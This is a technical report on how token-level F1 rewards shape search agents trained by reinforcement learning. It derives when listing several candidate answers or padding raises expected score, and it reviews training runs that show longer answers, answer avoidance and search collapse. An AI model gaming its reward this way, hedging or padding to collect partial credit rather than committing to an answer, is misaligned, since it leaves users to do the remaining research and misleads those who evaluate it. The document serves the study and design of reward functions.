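# Answer padding and hedging under token-level F1 rewards

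## How search agents are rewarded by word overlap

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search engine, reading the results and writing a final answer. Since early 2025, many research groups have trained such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A common scoring rule is token-level F1, which measures how much the wording of the final answer overlaps with that of a reference answer from the dataset. Because F1 gives partial credit, an unsure agent can sometimes earn a higher average score by giving two candidate answers instead of one.

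Take the question "Who wrote Frankenstein?", with "Mary Shelley" as the reference. Here are three answers under three scoring rules:

| Final answer | Exact match | Cover match | Token-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Mary Shelley wrote the novel Frankenstein | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

Exact match (EM) is the strictest of the three. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines it as 1 if the answer equals any of the reference answers after some tidying of case and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Cover match is much looser, giving 1 whenever the reference appears anywhere in the answer. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call it cover exact match in *R1-Searcher* and use it to evaluate their agent.

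Most people would accept the full sentence and reject the two-name answer, but none of the rules distinguishes between them. Both answers fail exact match, pass cover match, and score 0.57 under F1. "Percy Shelley" alone scores 0.5 under F1 because the surname matches, though a person would give it no credit.

### A training run

In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model is prompted to reason inside one pair of tags and to put any search query inside another. When the model closes a search tag, the software pauses it, runs the query, pastes the top results into the text and lets the model continue. Each attempt, called a rollout, ends when the model writes something between answer tags or uses up its allowance of actions. The prompt also specifies that the answer should be given "without detailed illustrations", so the model starts with an instruction to be brief, whatever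 the reward later teaches it.

The reward is computed only from the text between the answer tags. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as zero at every step until the end of the episode, when the model receives a single reward for the whole chain of reasoning and searching. The training update skips the text that the search engine returned, since the model did not write it.

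How a rollout's reward changes the model depends on the rewards of the other rollouts. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same question. GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to train an agent on the live web. Each training step used 256 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts in total, and each rollout could make up to ten tool calls.

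Because each rollout is compared with the others in its group, a partly correct answer can get as large an advantage as a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Mary Shelley" and three of four rollouts give names that share no word with it, so they score 0. The fourth writes "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley" and scores 0.57. Its advantage is about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. If the fourth had written only "Mary Shelley" and scored 1, its advantage would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of a lone non-zero reward. If one group contains both answers and two failures, the correct answer gets about 1.4 and the two-name answer still gets a positive advantage, about 0.4. Under exact match, the two-name answer would count as a failure in either group.

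That arithmetic applies to GRPO as Chen and colleagues use it. For agents trained with other algorithms, a higher score still helps a rollout, but the size of the effect will differ.

### Computing the score

F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

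F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Write IN for the number of shared words, PN for the number of words in the answer and RN for the number in the reference. Precision is then IN/PN, recall is IN/RN, and the formula simplifies to the version most of the search-agent papers print:

F1 = 2 × IN / (PN + RN)

For the full sentence about Frankenstein, the program first drops "the", which leaves five words. Two of them match, so precision is 2/5, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. *Question Answering Rewards*, in the documentation for the agent-training software library AgentFly, gives a similar example with the sample answer "Paris is the capital" and the reference "Paris". Dropping "the" leaves three words, one of which matches, so F1 is 0.5.

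The metric came to search agents from reading comprehension. *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about passages of text, introduced exact match and F1 to measure accuracy. It also reported human scores, treating one person's answer as the prediction and other people's answers as references. People reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The mismatches came mostly from inessential phrases, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" where another person had written "monsoon trough". That pair scores 0.67 on F1 and 0 on exact match, which is a fair argument for partial credit when no model is being trained to raise the score.

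Before any counting, a program normalizes both texts. The code in Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* does this in a fixed order:

1. It converts everything to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation.
3. It removes the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. It collapses extra white space.

These normalization steps have side effects. The version of the code on Hugging Face deletes punctuation marks without leaving a space, so "Jean-Paul Sartre" becomes the two words "jeanpaul sartre" and scores only 0.4 against the reference "Jean Paul Sartre". A comma between two candidate answers is also deleted, so it doesn't lower the score, but "or" does because it counts as a word. If the reference is "Mary Shelley", the answer "Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley" scores 0.67, while "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley" scores 0.57.

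Implementations also vary. Zheng and colleagues say they normalize answers by lowercasing them and handling punctuation. If their code does no more than that, "The Beatles" scores 0.67 against "Beatles", while the SQuAD script, which also removes articles, gives 1. For yes/no questions, AgentFly gives 0 to any answer that doesn't match exactly, including "yes or no".

Many questions have several acceptable references, such as a full name and a short one. The usual practice, which also dates from *SQuAD*, is to compute F1 against each reference and keep the highest score, so adding a reference can raise the score but never lower it.

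*SQuAD* computes F1 on bags of words, so a word that occurs twice counts twice. *PiCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, defines F1 on sets, so a repeated word counts once. If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris Paris Paris" scores 0.5 under the bag rule and 1 under the set rule. The set rule also raises the score of an answer that lists candidates with a shared name. If the reference is "Mary Shelley", the answer "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley" rises from 0.57 to 0.67 because the second "Shelley" no longer adds to the length. A paper can print the set formula while its code runs the standard script, so set notation alone is not enough to infer an agent's actual reward.

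### DeepResearcher's reward and the spread of F1

DeepResearcher gives a rollout a reward of −1 if its format is wrong, for example because a tag is missing. Otherwise, the reward is the word-level F1 score of the final answer. The reward has no separate term for the length of the answer or the number of candidates in it.

Zheng and colleagues say they chose F1 because their training questions come from open-domain datasets with short reference answers. They add that long-form answers may need a more sophisticated measure. In testing, they used both F1 and a language model judge to score the answers, and the judge's scores were higher than the F1 scores on all seven test sets.

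Zheng and colleagues observed that their agent sometimes declined to answer when it had not found the information. They remarked that current question-answering metrics do not account for this kind of reliability, and their own reward does not either. A well-formatted refusal that shares no word with the reference scores 0, the same as a wrong name. Since F1 is never negative, an agent with no better answer loses nothing by guessing and may gain.

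Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with exact match in 2025, but Wan and colleagues call F1 the more commonly used training reward. They cite seven earlier works that trained with it, and used it themselves before moving to a model judge. Systems that use F1 differ mostly in the other parts of the reward. R1-Searcher subtracts 2 for a bad format, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, give 0 for one and apply F1 to the agent's search queries as well as its answers. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleDeepSearcher*, trained mainly on worked examples and used an F1 reward only in a follow-up experiment. The practice has continued into 2026. *AutoSearch* (2026), for instance, uses F1 to score the agent's intermediate answers and rewards each improvement on the best score so far.

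In ReSearch, Chen and colleagues set the reward to the F1 score whenever it is above zero, and to 0.1 when the score is zero but the format is correct. If the reference is one word, a 20-word answer that contains it has an F1 of 0.095, which is less than the 0.1 given to a short, well-formatted answer that is completely wrong. This penalty looks like an accident of the design, and it affects only very long answers.

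*MemSearcher* (2025) uses nearly the same rule in training but evaluates the finished agent by exact match. An agent trained this way can earn reward for answers that count as wrong in the evaluation.

Developers give different and partly conflicting reasons for preferring F1. *R-Search* (2025) chose it as "moderately strict", and Wan and colleagues likewise object that exact match penalizes correct answers for their wording. *ZeroSearch* (2025), however, reports that early runs with exact match led the model to write excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the correct one, and that it adopted F1 to stop this. This is puzzling, because strict exact match gives no reward for an answer with extra words. The behavior fits cover match much better, so one plausible explanation is that *ZeroSearch* used a cover-style check under the name of exact match. Its report is an observation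 from preliminary experiments, not a measured comparison.

F1 penalizes long answers more than cover match does, because every extra word lowers precision, but it penalizes them less than exact match does.

### Padding, hedging and two kinds of length

Extra words in an answer can be padding or hedging. Padding adds words that name no further candidate, as in "Mary Shelley wrote the novel Frankenstein". Hedging gives two or more competing candidates when the question has one answer, as in "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley". A list is not hedging if the question asks for one. Padding may be harmless or even help the reader. For example, "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" counts as padding against the two-word reference but is no worse an answer. Hedging leaves the reader to choose between the candidates. The opening table shows that the two can get equal F1 scores, so finding out which one an agent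 has learned requires reading its answers as well as its scores.

Papers on search agents often plot response length, sometimes labeled just "length". Response length covers the whole output, including the reasoning and the search steps, so these plots don't show answer length, which is the number of words or tokens in the final answer only.

A change in total response length doesn't show whether the final answers grew or shrank. In DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues show that response length kept rising throughout training, and they attribute the rise to more double-checking, refinement and planning. When Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with an F1 reward to an agent that could already search well, its responses became significantly shorter, but the text between the answer tags could still have grown. In a separate comparison by Sun and colleagues, training on worked examples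 cut one model's average output length from 867 to 582, a drop that would have hidden an increase in its final answers from two words to five.

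## When listing candidates or adding words raises expected F1

Whether hedging raises expected F1 depends on how sure the agent is. On any one question, no answer scores higher than the reference itself, repeated word for word. But an agent trains on thousands of questions, and on many of them its searches leave it undecided between several candidates. Suppose its first choice is right on 40% of the questions where it is undecided in the same way. Then 0.4 is the probability that matters for training, and strategies can be compared by their average F1 over those questions, which is called the expected F1.

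### Listing candidates

Take a list of k candidates, each m words long, with no words in common, and suppose one of them is the reference. The list has km words, the reference has m, and m words match:

F1 = 2m / (km + m) = 2 / (k + 1)

The length of the names cancels out. A correct name alone scores 1, and a list that includes it scores 0.67 with two names, 0.5 with three and 0.4 with four. A list of any length without the reference scores 0.

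Del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009), in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, derived this formula long before anyone trained a search agent on F1. They studied classifiers that may return several classes for one item, such as a set of possible diseases for a patient in a screening program. They also worked out how long the list should be. Let p1, p2 and so on be the probabilities of the candidates, from most to least likely. The best list of k names consists of the k most likely ones, and its expected score is:

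Expected F1 = 2 × (p1 + … + pk) / (k + 1)

Comparing this with the score of a list one name longer gives the condition for adding the next candidate:

(k + 1) × p(k+1) > p1 + … + pk

For a second candidate, this reduces to p2 > p1/2, so adding the second name raises expected F1 when it is more than half as likely as the first. Adding a third name raises it when that name is more than a third as likely as the first two together. Del Coz and colleagues prove that once an extra name fails to raise the expected score, making the list even longer won't raise it either, so one can go through the candidates from most to least likely and stop at the first that doesn't raise the score.

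The two cases below are scored under each of the three rules. The calculations are original to this report and assume names of equal length, with no shared words and no connecting word such as "or".

| Candidate probabilities | Names in the answer | Exact match | Cover match | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | Two | 0 | 0.70 | 0.467 |
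| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | Three | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.7, 0.2 | One | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7, 0.2 | Two | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In the first case, listing two names gives the highest expected F1. The second name's probability of 0.3 is well above half of 0.4, but the third name's probability of 0.2 is below the 0.233 (a third of 0.7) it would need to exceed. In the second case, the agent does best to give one name, because 0.2 is less than half of 0.7.

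Exact match favors one name in both cases. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives the general result that the most probable answer is the best prediction under a loss that, like exact match, treats every imperfect answer as a complete failure. Cover match has the opposite flaw, since every additional name with any chance of being right raises the expected score, however long the list already is.

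Listing several candidates raises expected F1 only modestly. If two candidates each have a 0.5 probability of being correct, naming both raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.667. With three candidates at one third each, naming all three raises it from 0.333 to 0.5. Both gains are one sixth, which is the most that any list of unrelated, equally long names can gain over the best single name (own calculation). The expected score of such a list is always less than double that of the best single name.

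Outside question answering, researchers often want a model to hedge. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, argue that an uncertain classifier should preferably return a set of candidates, and look for the best balance between including the right class and keeping the set small. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) notes that, for one family of scores that discount larger sets, the best set always includes the most probable class, so it contains the right answer at least as often as a single best guess would. The same is true of the F1 list, which always starts with the most probable name. But while a doctor who receives two possible diagnoses can order another test, someone who asks a search agent for a book's author and gets several names has to do the remaining research alone.

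The calculation takes the probabilities as given, but del Coz and colleagues caution that in practice a classifier only has estimates of them. In their experiments, the quality of those estimates determined how good the predicted sets were. A search agent never has to state a probability, because training adjusts its habits according to their scores, but it does have to distinguish questions it is sure about from those it isn't. If half the questions are certain and the other half have candidates at 0.4 and 0.3, an agent that always gives one name averages 0.70, one that always gives two averages 0.567, and one that gives two only when unsure averages 0.733 (own calculation). An agent that can't tell these questions apart therefore scores higher by always giving one name.

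### A rule for individual words

F1 counts words, so the same reasoning also applies to parts of names, dates and descriptions. Suppose the reference has a fixed length of R words. The answer has n different words, and S is the sum of their probabilities of being in the reference, which is also the expected number of matches. The expected score is:

Expected F1 = 2S / (n + R)

Adding a word that has probability q of being in the reference changes the expected F1 from 2S / (n + R) to 2(S + q) / (n + 1 + R). The new score is higher when q > S / (n + R), that is, when the word's probability of being in the reference exceeds half the old score.

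The first case in the table can be used to check the rule if each name is a single word. With only the first name, the expected score is 0.40 and the cut-off is 0.20, so adding the second name, which has probability 0.3, raises the score. The score becomes 0.467 and the cut-off 0.233, which excludes the third name, with probability 0.2. The rule also applies to adding several words at once if q is their average probability.

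This short derivation is this report's own adaptation of a result from classification. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with accurate probabilities gets the highest F1 by labeling an item positive whenever its probability is at least half of that highest F1. For a search agent, the items are words and the positive ones are the words of the reference. The paper's cut-off uses the final score, while the rule above uses the running score, but both stop at the same word because the running score peaks where the next word falls below the cut-off.

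Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cut-off can't exceed 0.5, so a word that is more likely than not to be in the reference is always worth adding. The cut-off falls with the expected score and is zero for an empty answer, so an agent that expects a low score can gain by adding words that are unlikely to be in the reference.

The value of a word also depends on the other words available. Adding a word with a probability of 0.3 raises expected F1 if the other word has a probability of 0.4, but not if it has a probability of 0.7. Lipton and colleagues describe the same effect in batches of items. An item with a probability of 0.1 gets a positive label if it is the most likely one in its batch. If the batch is large and all the other items have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the cut-off is about 1/3 and the same item gets a negative label.

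They also trained a model to tag biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853, and set a separate cut-off for each term to maximize the average of the terms' F1 scores. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the cut-off 0.458. For "Platypus", which the model could barely predict, the best F1 was about 0.0005 and the cut-off about 0.0002, so low that the model applied the term to more than a third of the test documents. They prove that when a predictor has no information at all, labeling everything positive gives the highest expected F1.

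A search agent that finds ten candidates and has no way to choose between them is in a similar position. Listing one name scores 0.10 on average, and each added name raises the average, up to 0.18 for all ten, which is still low but the best available (own calculation).

### References of different lengths

The half-of-F1 rule assumes that the length of the reference is known, but often it isn't. Waegeman and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the general problem. For each possible answer length k, it weights every possible reference by its probability times 2 / (s + k), where s is the number of words in that reference. The value of a word is the total weight of the references that contain it. The algorithm forms an answer from the k words with the highest values for each k, then keeps the answer with the highest expected score.

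A word can therefore be very likely to appear in the reference and still be a poor choice. In an example from Waegeman and colleagues, restated here in terms of words, a one-word reference has a probability of 0.39. Two six-word references have probabilities of 0.2 each and share one word, so that word has a probability of 0.40, the highest of any word. An answer with only the shared word has an expected F1 of just 0.11, because it matches only one of the six words in either reference. The one-word reference has an expected F1 of 0.39 when given as the answer, which is the best possible.

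The threshold for adding a second candidate also depends on length, and it is one half only when the two names are equally long. If the agent's first choice has three words and the alternative has one, adding the alternative raises expected F1 when it is more than 0.36 times as likely as the first choice, because the short name barely dilutes the long one. If the first choice has one word and the alternative has three, the threshold is 0.7 (own calculations, again with no shared words).

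Waegeman and colleagues also calculated the most F1 a predictor can lose by always giving the single most probable answer, as exact match requires. This worst-case loss is 0.49 with three possible items and 0.87 with ten, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. It can exceed the limit of one sixth given above because that limit applies only to candidates that share no words. Large losses can occur when many likely references overlap heavily with each other but not with the most probable one.

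For example, suppose the reference has a 0.10 probability of being a one-word name and a 0.09 probability of being each of ten ten-word phrases. The phrases differ only in their last word, and none contains the name. Answering with the name, the most probable reference, gives an expected F1 of 0.10. Answering with the nine words the phrases share gives 0.85, though it can never be an exact match. Short factual references rarely follow this pattern, so the one-sixth limit is the better guide to the questions that most search agents train on.

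### Padding

An agent that knows the answer has no reason to add words. If the correct answer has m words and the agent adds w others, precision falls, recall stays at 1, and the score is:

F1 = 2m / (2m + w)

Extra words lower F1 most when the correct answer is short. One extra word lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 for a one-word answer, 0.80 for a two-word answer and 0.91 for a five-word answer. Five extra words lower it to 0.29, 0.44 and 0.67, respectively.

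The agent may know the fact but not the wording of the reference. In that case, adding a word raises expected F1 if the reference is more likely than not to contain it. If the reference is either "Mary Shelley" or "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", wrongly including the middle name lowers F1 by 0.2, as does wrongly omitting it, so the break-even probability is exactly one half.

When the agent is unsure of the fact itself, the same padding can start to pay. Suppose a set of questions asks for the city where someone was born. The agent knows that the birthplace is in Illinois, and 30% of the references add the name of the state. The figures below are own calculations, for one-word city names:

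| How often the agent's city is right | City only | City and "Illinois" |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 40% of the time | 0.36 | 0.40 |

An agent that is sure of the city should leave out "Illinois", since the word is probably not in the reference. But if the agent is right about the city only 40% of the time, it should include the state, which sometimes earns half credit when the city is wrong. Uncertainty makes this kind of padding worthwhile, just as it does hedging.

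F1 therefore favors short answers from a confident agent and somewhat longer ones from an uncertain agent. If an agent gets better at finding the facts, the advantage of longer answers shrinks, so the effect on average answer length is hard to predict from the formula alone. Measuring it takes a training run.

### Connecting words and shared words

The threshold of one half assumes that the agent can write two names with nothing between them that counts as a word. A comma meets this condition, but "or" adds one wrong word, so two m-word names joined by it score 2m / (3m + 1) if one of them is right. The following are own calculations:

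| Words in each name | Score with a comma | Score with "or" | How likely the second name must be, relative to the first, for "or" to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | More than 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | More than 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | More than 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | More than 0.60 |

Joining two one-word names with "or" would raise expected F1 only if the second candidate were more likely than the first, which is impossible by definition, so "Paris or Lyon" can at best tie with "Paris". If the candidates have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, giving only the first has an expected score of 0.40. Joining them with "or" scores 0.35 for one-word names, 0.40 for two-word names and 0.42 for three-word names, so the 0.067 gain from joining them with a comma disappears or nearly disappears. Fuller sentences do worse: when one of the cities is right, "It is either Paris or Lyon" scores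 0.29, compared with 0.5 for "Paris or Lyon".

If the scoring code deletes punctuation without leaving a space, a slash can't replace the comma, because "Paris/Lyon" becomes the single word "parislyon" and scores 0 against either city. Bare lists get the highest F1 of any hedge, but they are less natural to write than a phrase with "or".

Words that the candidates have in common shrink the incentive from the other side, by raising the score of a wrong commitment. Wan and colleagues report a case where an agent answered "June 16, 1909" and the reference was "June 16, 1911". The answer scored 0.67 because the day and month matched. Suppose an agent knows the day and month and considers the two years equally likely. These are its options (own calculations):

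| Answer | Expected F1 |
|---|---|
| June 16, 1911 | 0.833 |
| June 16, 1911, 1909 | 0.857 |
| June 16, 1911 or 1909 | 0.75 |
| June 16 | 0.80 |

Listing both years raises expected F1 by only 0.024, and only if the agent leaves out "or". With "or", the answer has a lower expected F1 than one with no year. Even without "or", listing both years no longer helps once one of them has a probability above 0.57.

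A shared surname has a similar effect, though it depends on how the code counts repeated words. If "Mary Shelley" and "Percy Shelley" are equally likely, answering with just one of them gives an expected F1 of 0.75, because the surname matches either way. Answering "Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley" scores 0.67 if repeated words count separately and 0.80 if they count once, so hedging raises expected F1 only when they count once. Wan and colleagues define F1 that way, as *PiCA* does.

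These effects limit the incentive to hedge to certain kinds of answers. Hedging raises expected F1 most clearly when two candidates are about equally likely and share no words, and the agent separates them with only a comma.

### How group-relative training changes the incentive

The comparisons so far use average scores. GRPO trains on advantages instead, and dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much a hedge gains or loses.

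Wan and colleagues ran GRPO with groups of eight rollouts and computed the standard deviation by dividing by n − 1, or seven. As in the earlier group of four, the size of a lone non-zero score cancels out, so its advantage is always 7/√8, or 2.47. A comma-separated hedge that scores 0.67 among seven zeros therefore gets the same advantage as a correct answer would in its place, and F1's penalty for listing has no effect on the advantage.

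The result is different when other rollouts succeed. These figures are own calculations from the formula that Wan and colleagues print:

| The other seven rollouts | Advantage of the hedge | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven wrong | +2.47 | – | −0.35 |
| One correct, six wrong | +1.16 | +2.00 | −0.53 |
| Four correct, three wrong | +0.17 | +0.84 | −1.18 |
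| Seven correct | −2.47 | +0.35 | – |

Among seven correct answers, the hedge gets an advantage of −2.47, the same as a completely wrong answer would get. GRPO therefore rewards the hedge as much as a fully correct answer when the rest of the group fails the question, and penalizes it as much as a completely wrong answer when the rest of the group gets the question right.

The threshold of one half therefore no longer reliably predicts which answers training will favor. In the earlier example, where the candidates have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, a hedge has higher expected F1 than the first candidate alone. If the other seven rollouts all give the first candidate, the hedge's advantage is −2.47 on the 40% of questions where they are right and +2.47 on the 30% where the second candidate is right. On the rest, every rollout scores 0, so the hedge's advantage is 0. Its average advantage is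 about −0.25, so training discourages the hedge even though it would raise the average score. In a group like this, training would encourage the hedge only if the second candidate were more likely than the first.

The opposite can happen when one rollout finds a useful page that the others miss. Suppose the page leaves two candidates, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 of being correct, and the other seven rollouts are all wrong. Committing to the first candidate gets an average advantage of 1.73, and naming both gets 2.23, so training would favor the hedge even though committing has the higher expected F1. In such groups the advantage depends only on whether the answer contains the reference, as it does under cover match. The distortion is therefore most likely to encourage hedging on hard questions, where most rollouts fail, and to discourage it where the agent has a settled first choice.

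Some training methods don't divide by the spread of the group's rewards. Wan and colleagues list two, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. Without the division, a lone hedge among seven failures gets 0.58 and a lone correct answer gets 0.88, which preserves the two-thirds ratio between their scores. Wan and colleagues call the division a source of bias, but they found no clear gain in performance with Dr. GRPO. They tested it after switching from F1 to a model judge, so the result is weak evidence of how the division treats partial credit. The calculation doesn't apply to *PiCA* either, because it trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second model, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and its formula doesn't divide by the spread of a group.

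These methods also can't reinforce a hedge until a rollout contains one. If each of the eight rollouts gives a single wrong name that shares no word with the reference, they all score 0, every advantage is zero, and the question has no effect on the agent. If just one rollout lists the right name beside a wrong one, it earns partial credit under F1, and the update moves the agent toward both names.

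## Training runs that compare F1 with exact match

Four research groups have trained a search agent once with F1 and once with exact match, keeping most of the setup the same. Only Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, measured the length of the final answers, which were slightly longer under F1. Their F1-trained agent got lower test scores than the one trained on exact match, but the F1-trained agents scored higher in the other three comparisons.

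### Answer length under the two rewards

Xu and colleagues rebuilt Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues had trained with exact match, and changed one part of its training at a time. They call their final version Search-R1++. To compare rewards, they used PPO to train Qwen2.5 language models with 7 billion (7B) and 3 billion (3B) parameters. The training questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real search-engine queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and received three passages per query. As in the original Search-R1, the prompt asked for a brief answer.

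Over the first 250 of 600 training steps, the mean answer length was 2.85 under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. The 90th percentile was 4 under F1 and 3 under exact match. Xu and colleagues chose this period because training was still stable. They don't say whether they counted words or tokens.

The F1 answers were therefore 18% longer on average. The formula predicts longer answers from an agent that is often unsure, but a gap this small could arise in several ways. If the lengths are in words, adding one word to 43% of the answers would produce it. So would adding a second candidate of equal length to 18% of the answers (own calculations). The 90th percentile doesn't show which happened either, because a four-word answer could be two names or a single date, such as "on 12 December 1991". Xu and colleagues didn't sort the answers into padding and hedging, so their measurement is compatible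 with a fair amount of hedging or with none.

They also give no answer length for the model before training, so F1 may have lengthened the answers, exact match may have shortened them, or both may have happened. Because the two agents started out identical, an average over all 250 steps may understate how much their answer lengths differed by step 250.

### Test scores and answer avoidance

Xu and colleagues tested the agents on seven question sets and scored the answers by exact match and F1. The table gives the averages, including those for F1+, a modified reward explained below.

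| Model | Training reward | Exact-match score | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7B | Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7B | F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 3B | F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| 3B | Exact match | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| 3B | F1+ | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on F1 gave a lower average F1 score than training on exact match. At 3B the difference was only 0.002, which could easily be chance, and the F1-trained agent did better on NQ by both measures. At 7B the gap was clearer, although the F1-trained agent had a higher exact-match score on one dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.392 against 0.360).

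Xu and colleagues say that the longer answers hurt performance, but extra words can't account for most of the gap at 7B. Adding one word to a correct two-word answer lowers its exact-match score by 1 and its F1 score by only 0.2. If extra words were the main problem, the F1 gap would be a fraction of the exact-match gap, but the F1 gap is 0.025 and the exact-match gap is 0.031. A missing or completely wrong answer lowers both scores equally, so such answers fit the scores better.

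At several points during training, the F1-trained agent's overall score fell sharply, and the share of questions it answered fell at the same time. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and saw the same pattern with a 3B model.

To stop it, they added two small penalties:

F1+ = F1 − 0.1 (if the agent never searched) − 0.1 (if it gave no answer)

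An agent that searches still gets 0 for a completely wrong answer, but now gets −0.1 for giving no answer. An agent that neither searches nor answers gets −0.2, and one that answers correctly without searching gets 0.9. With these penalties, the drops disappeared, and F1+ gave the highest average scores at both model sizes.

The F1+ results don't isolate the effect of partial credit, because Xu and colleagues never trained an agent on exact match with the same penalties. They also didn't test the two penalties separately. Their runs with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, allow a rough comparison. Training on plain exact match gave average exact-match scores of 0.437 at 7B and 0.328 at 3B. Search-R1++, which uses REINFORCE with F1+, scored 0.442 and 0.331. Switching to F1 and adding both penalties therefore gained 0.005 and 0.003 under an algorithm that was stable with exact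 match.

The F1+ agent also earned more partial credit. Subtracting the average exact-match score from the average F1 score gives the credit an agent earned from answers that weren't exact matches. At 7B, this was 0.074 after exact-match training, 0.080 after F1 training and 0.096 after F1+ training (own calculations). Partial credit therefore accounts for about three quarters of the F1+ agent's lead in F1 score over the agent trained on exact match. This credit could come from padding, hedging or wrong answers that happened to share words with the reference. Xu and colleagues give no answer lengths for F1+, which has no term to discourage extra words.

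### Equal zeros don't explain the collapse

Xu and colleagues attribute answer avoidance to the fact that F1 gives a missing answer the same zero as a wrong one, so the agent loses nothing by skipping both the answer and the complex reasoning needed to reach it. But exact match also gives zero in both cases. It gives zero to partly correct answers too, while F1 gives them some reward, so an unsure agent has more reason to answer under F1 than under exact match. If equal zeros were enough to cause the collapse, exact match should be at least as prone to it.

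Agents trained on exact match did collapse in other experiments by Xu and colleagues. One experiment used PPO with a prompt that required the agent to reason inside tags whenever it received new information. Late in training, the agent filled its output with repeated reasoning tags and often failed to search or answer. In one example, it was asked when the first *Curious George* book came out. It found the year 1941, then got stuck repeating it inside reasoning tags. Xu and colleagues also call this answer avoidance. They report frequent collapses with GRPO and exact match as well, so the prompt and algorithm mattered in addition to the reward.

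The *Curious George* example suggests that some "avoidance" may be a failure to finish. In these experiments the agent could write at most 500 tokens per response. If its reasoning gets longer or starts to loop, it can reach that limit before it answers, even though it gains nothing by not answering. The answer rate falls whether the agent avoids answering or runs out of tokens, so the rate alone can't distinguish the two.

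*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how an agent trained with rewards that penalize errors can stop answering questions it can still solve. This account doesn't cover the F1 collapse because it requires that answering every question loses points, and answering never loses points under F1.

F1+ works because it scores a missing answer below a wrong one, so training pushes the agent back toward answering, whatever made it stop. This keeps the problem from growing, but it doesn't explain why the problem started in the F1 runs and not in the exact-match runs with the same prompt.

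Agents rewarded for their final answers can also collapse in the opposite way, by continuing to answer but no longer searching. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), which trained several cooperating agents, the share of attempts without a search rose from 0.5% to 100% between steps 300 and 400. Over the same steps, the share with a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%, while the exact-match score fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. The no-search penalty in F1+ targets this kind of failure. Penalizing searches can also do damage. *PiCA* tested F1 with a penalty for every search, and performance collapsed after step 100.

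### R1-Searcher's comparison of three rewards

In 2025, Song and colleagues found a large advantage for F1. They trained the 7B base version of Qwen2.5 on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, using exact match, cover match or F1 as the answer reward. They then tested the agents on those two sets and on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that combine several facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed cover match.

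| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The average is 20.9 percentage points (52.6%) higher under F1 than under exact match. Almost all of the difference comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, the difference is only 3.4 points.

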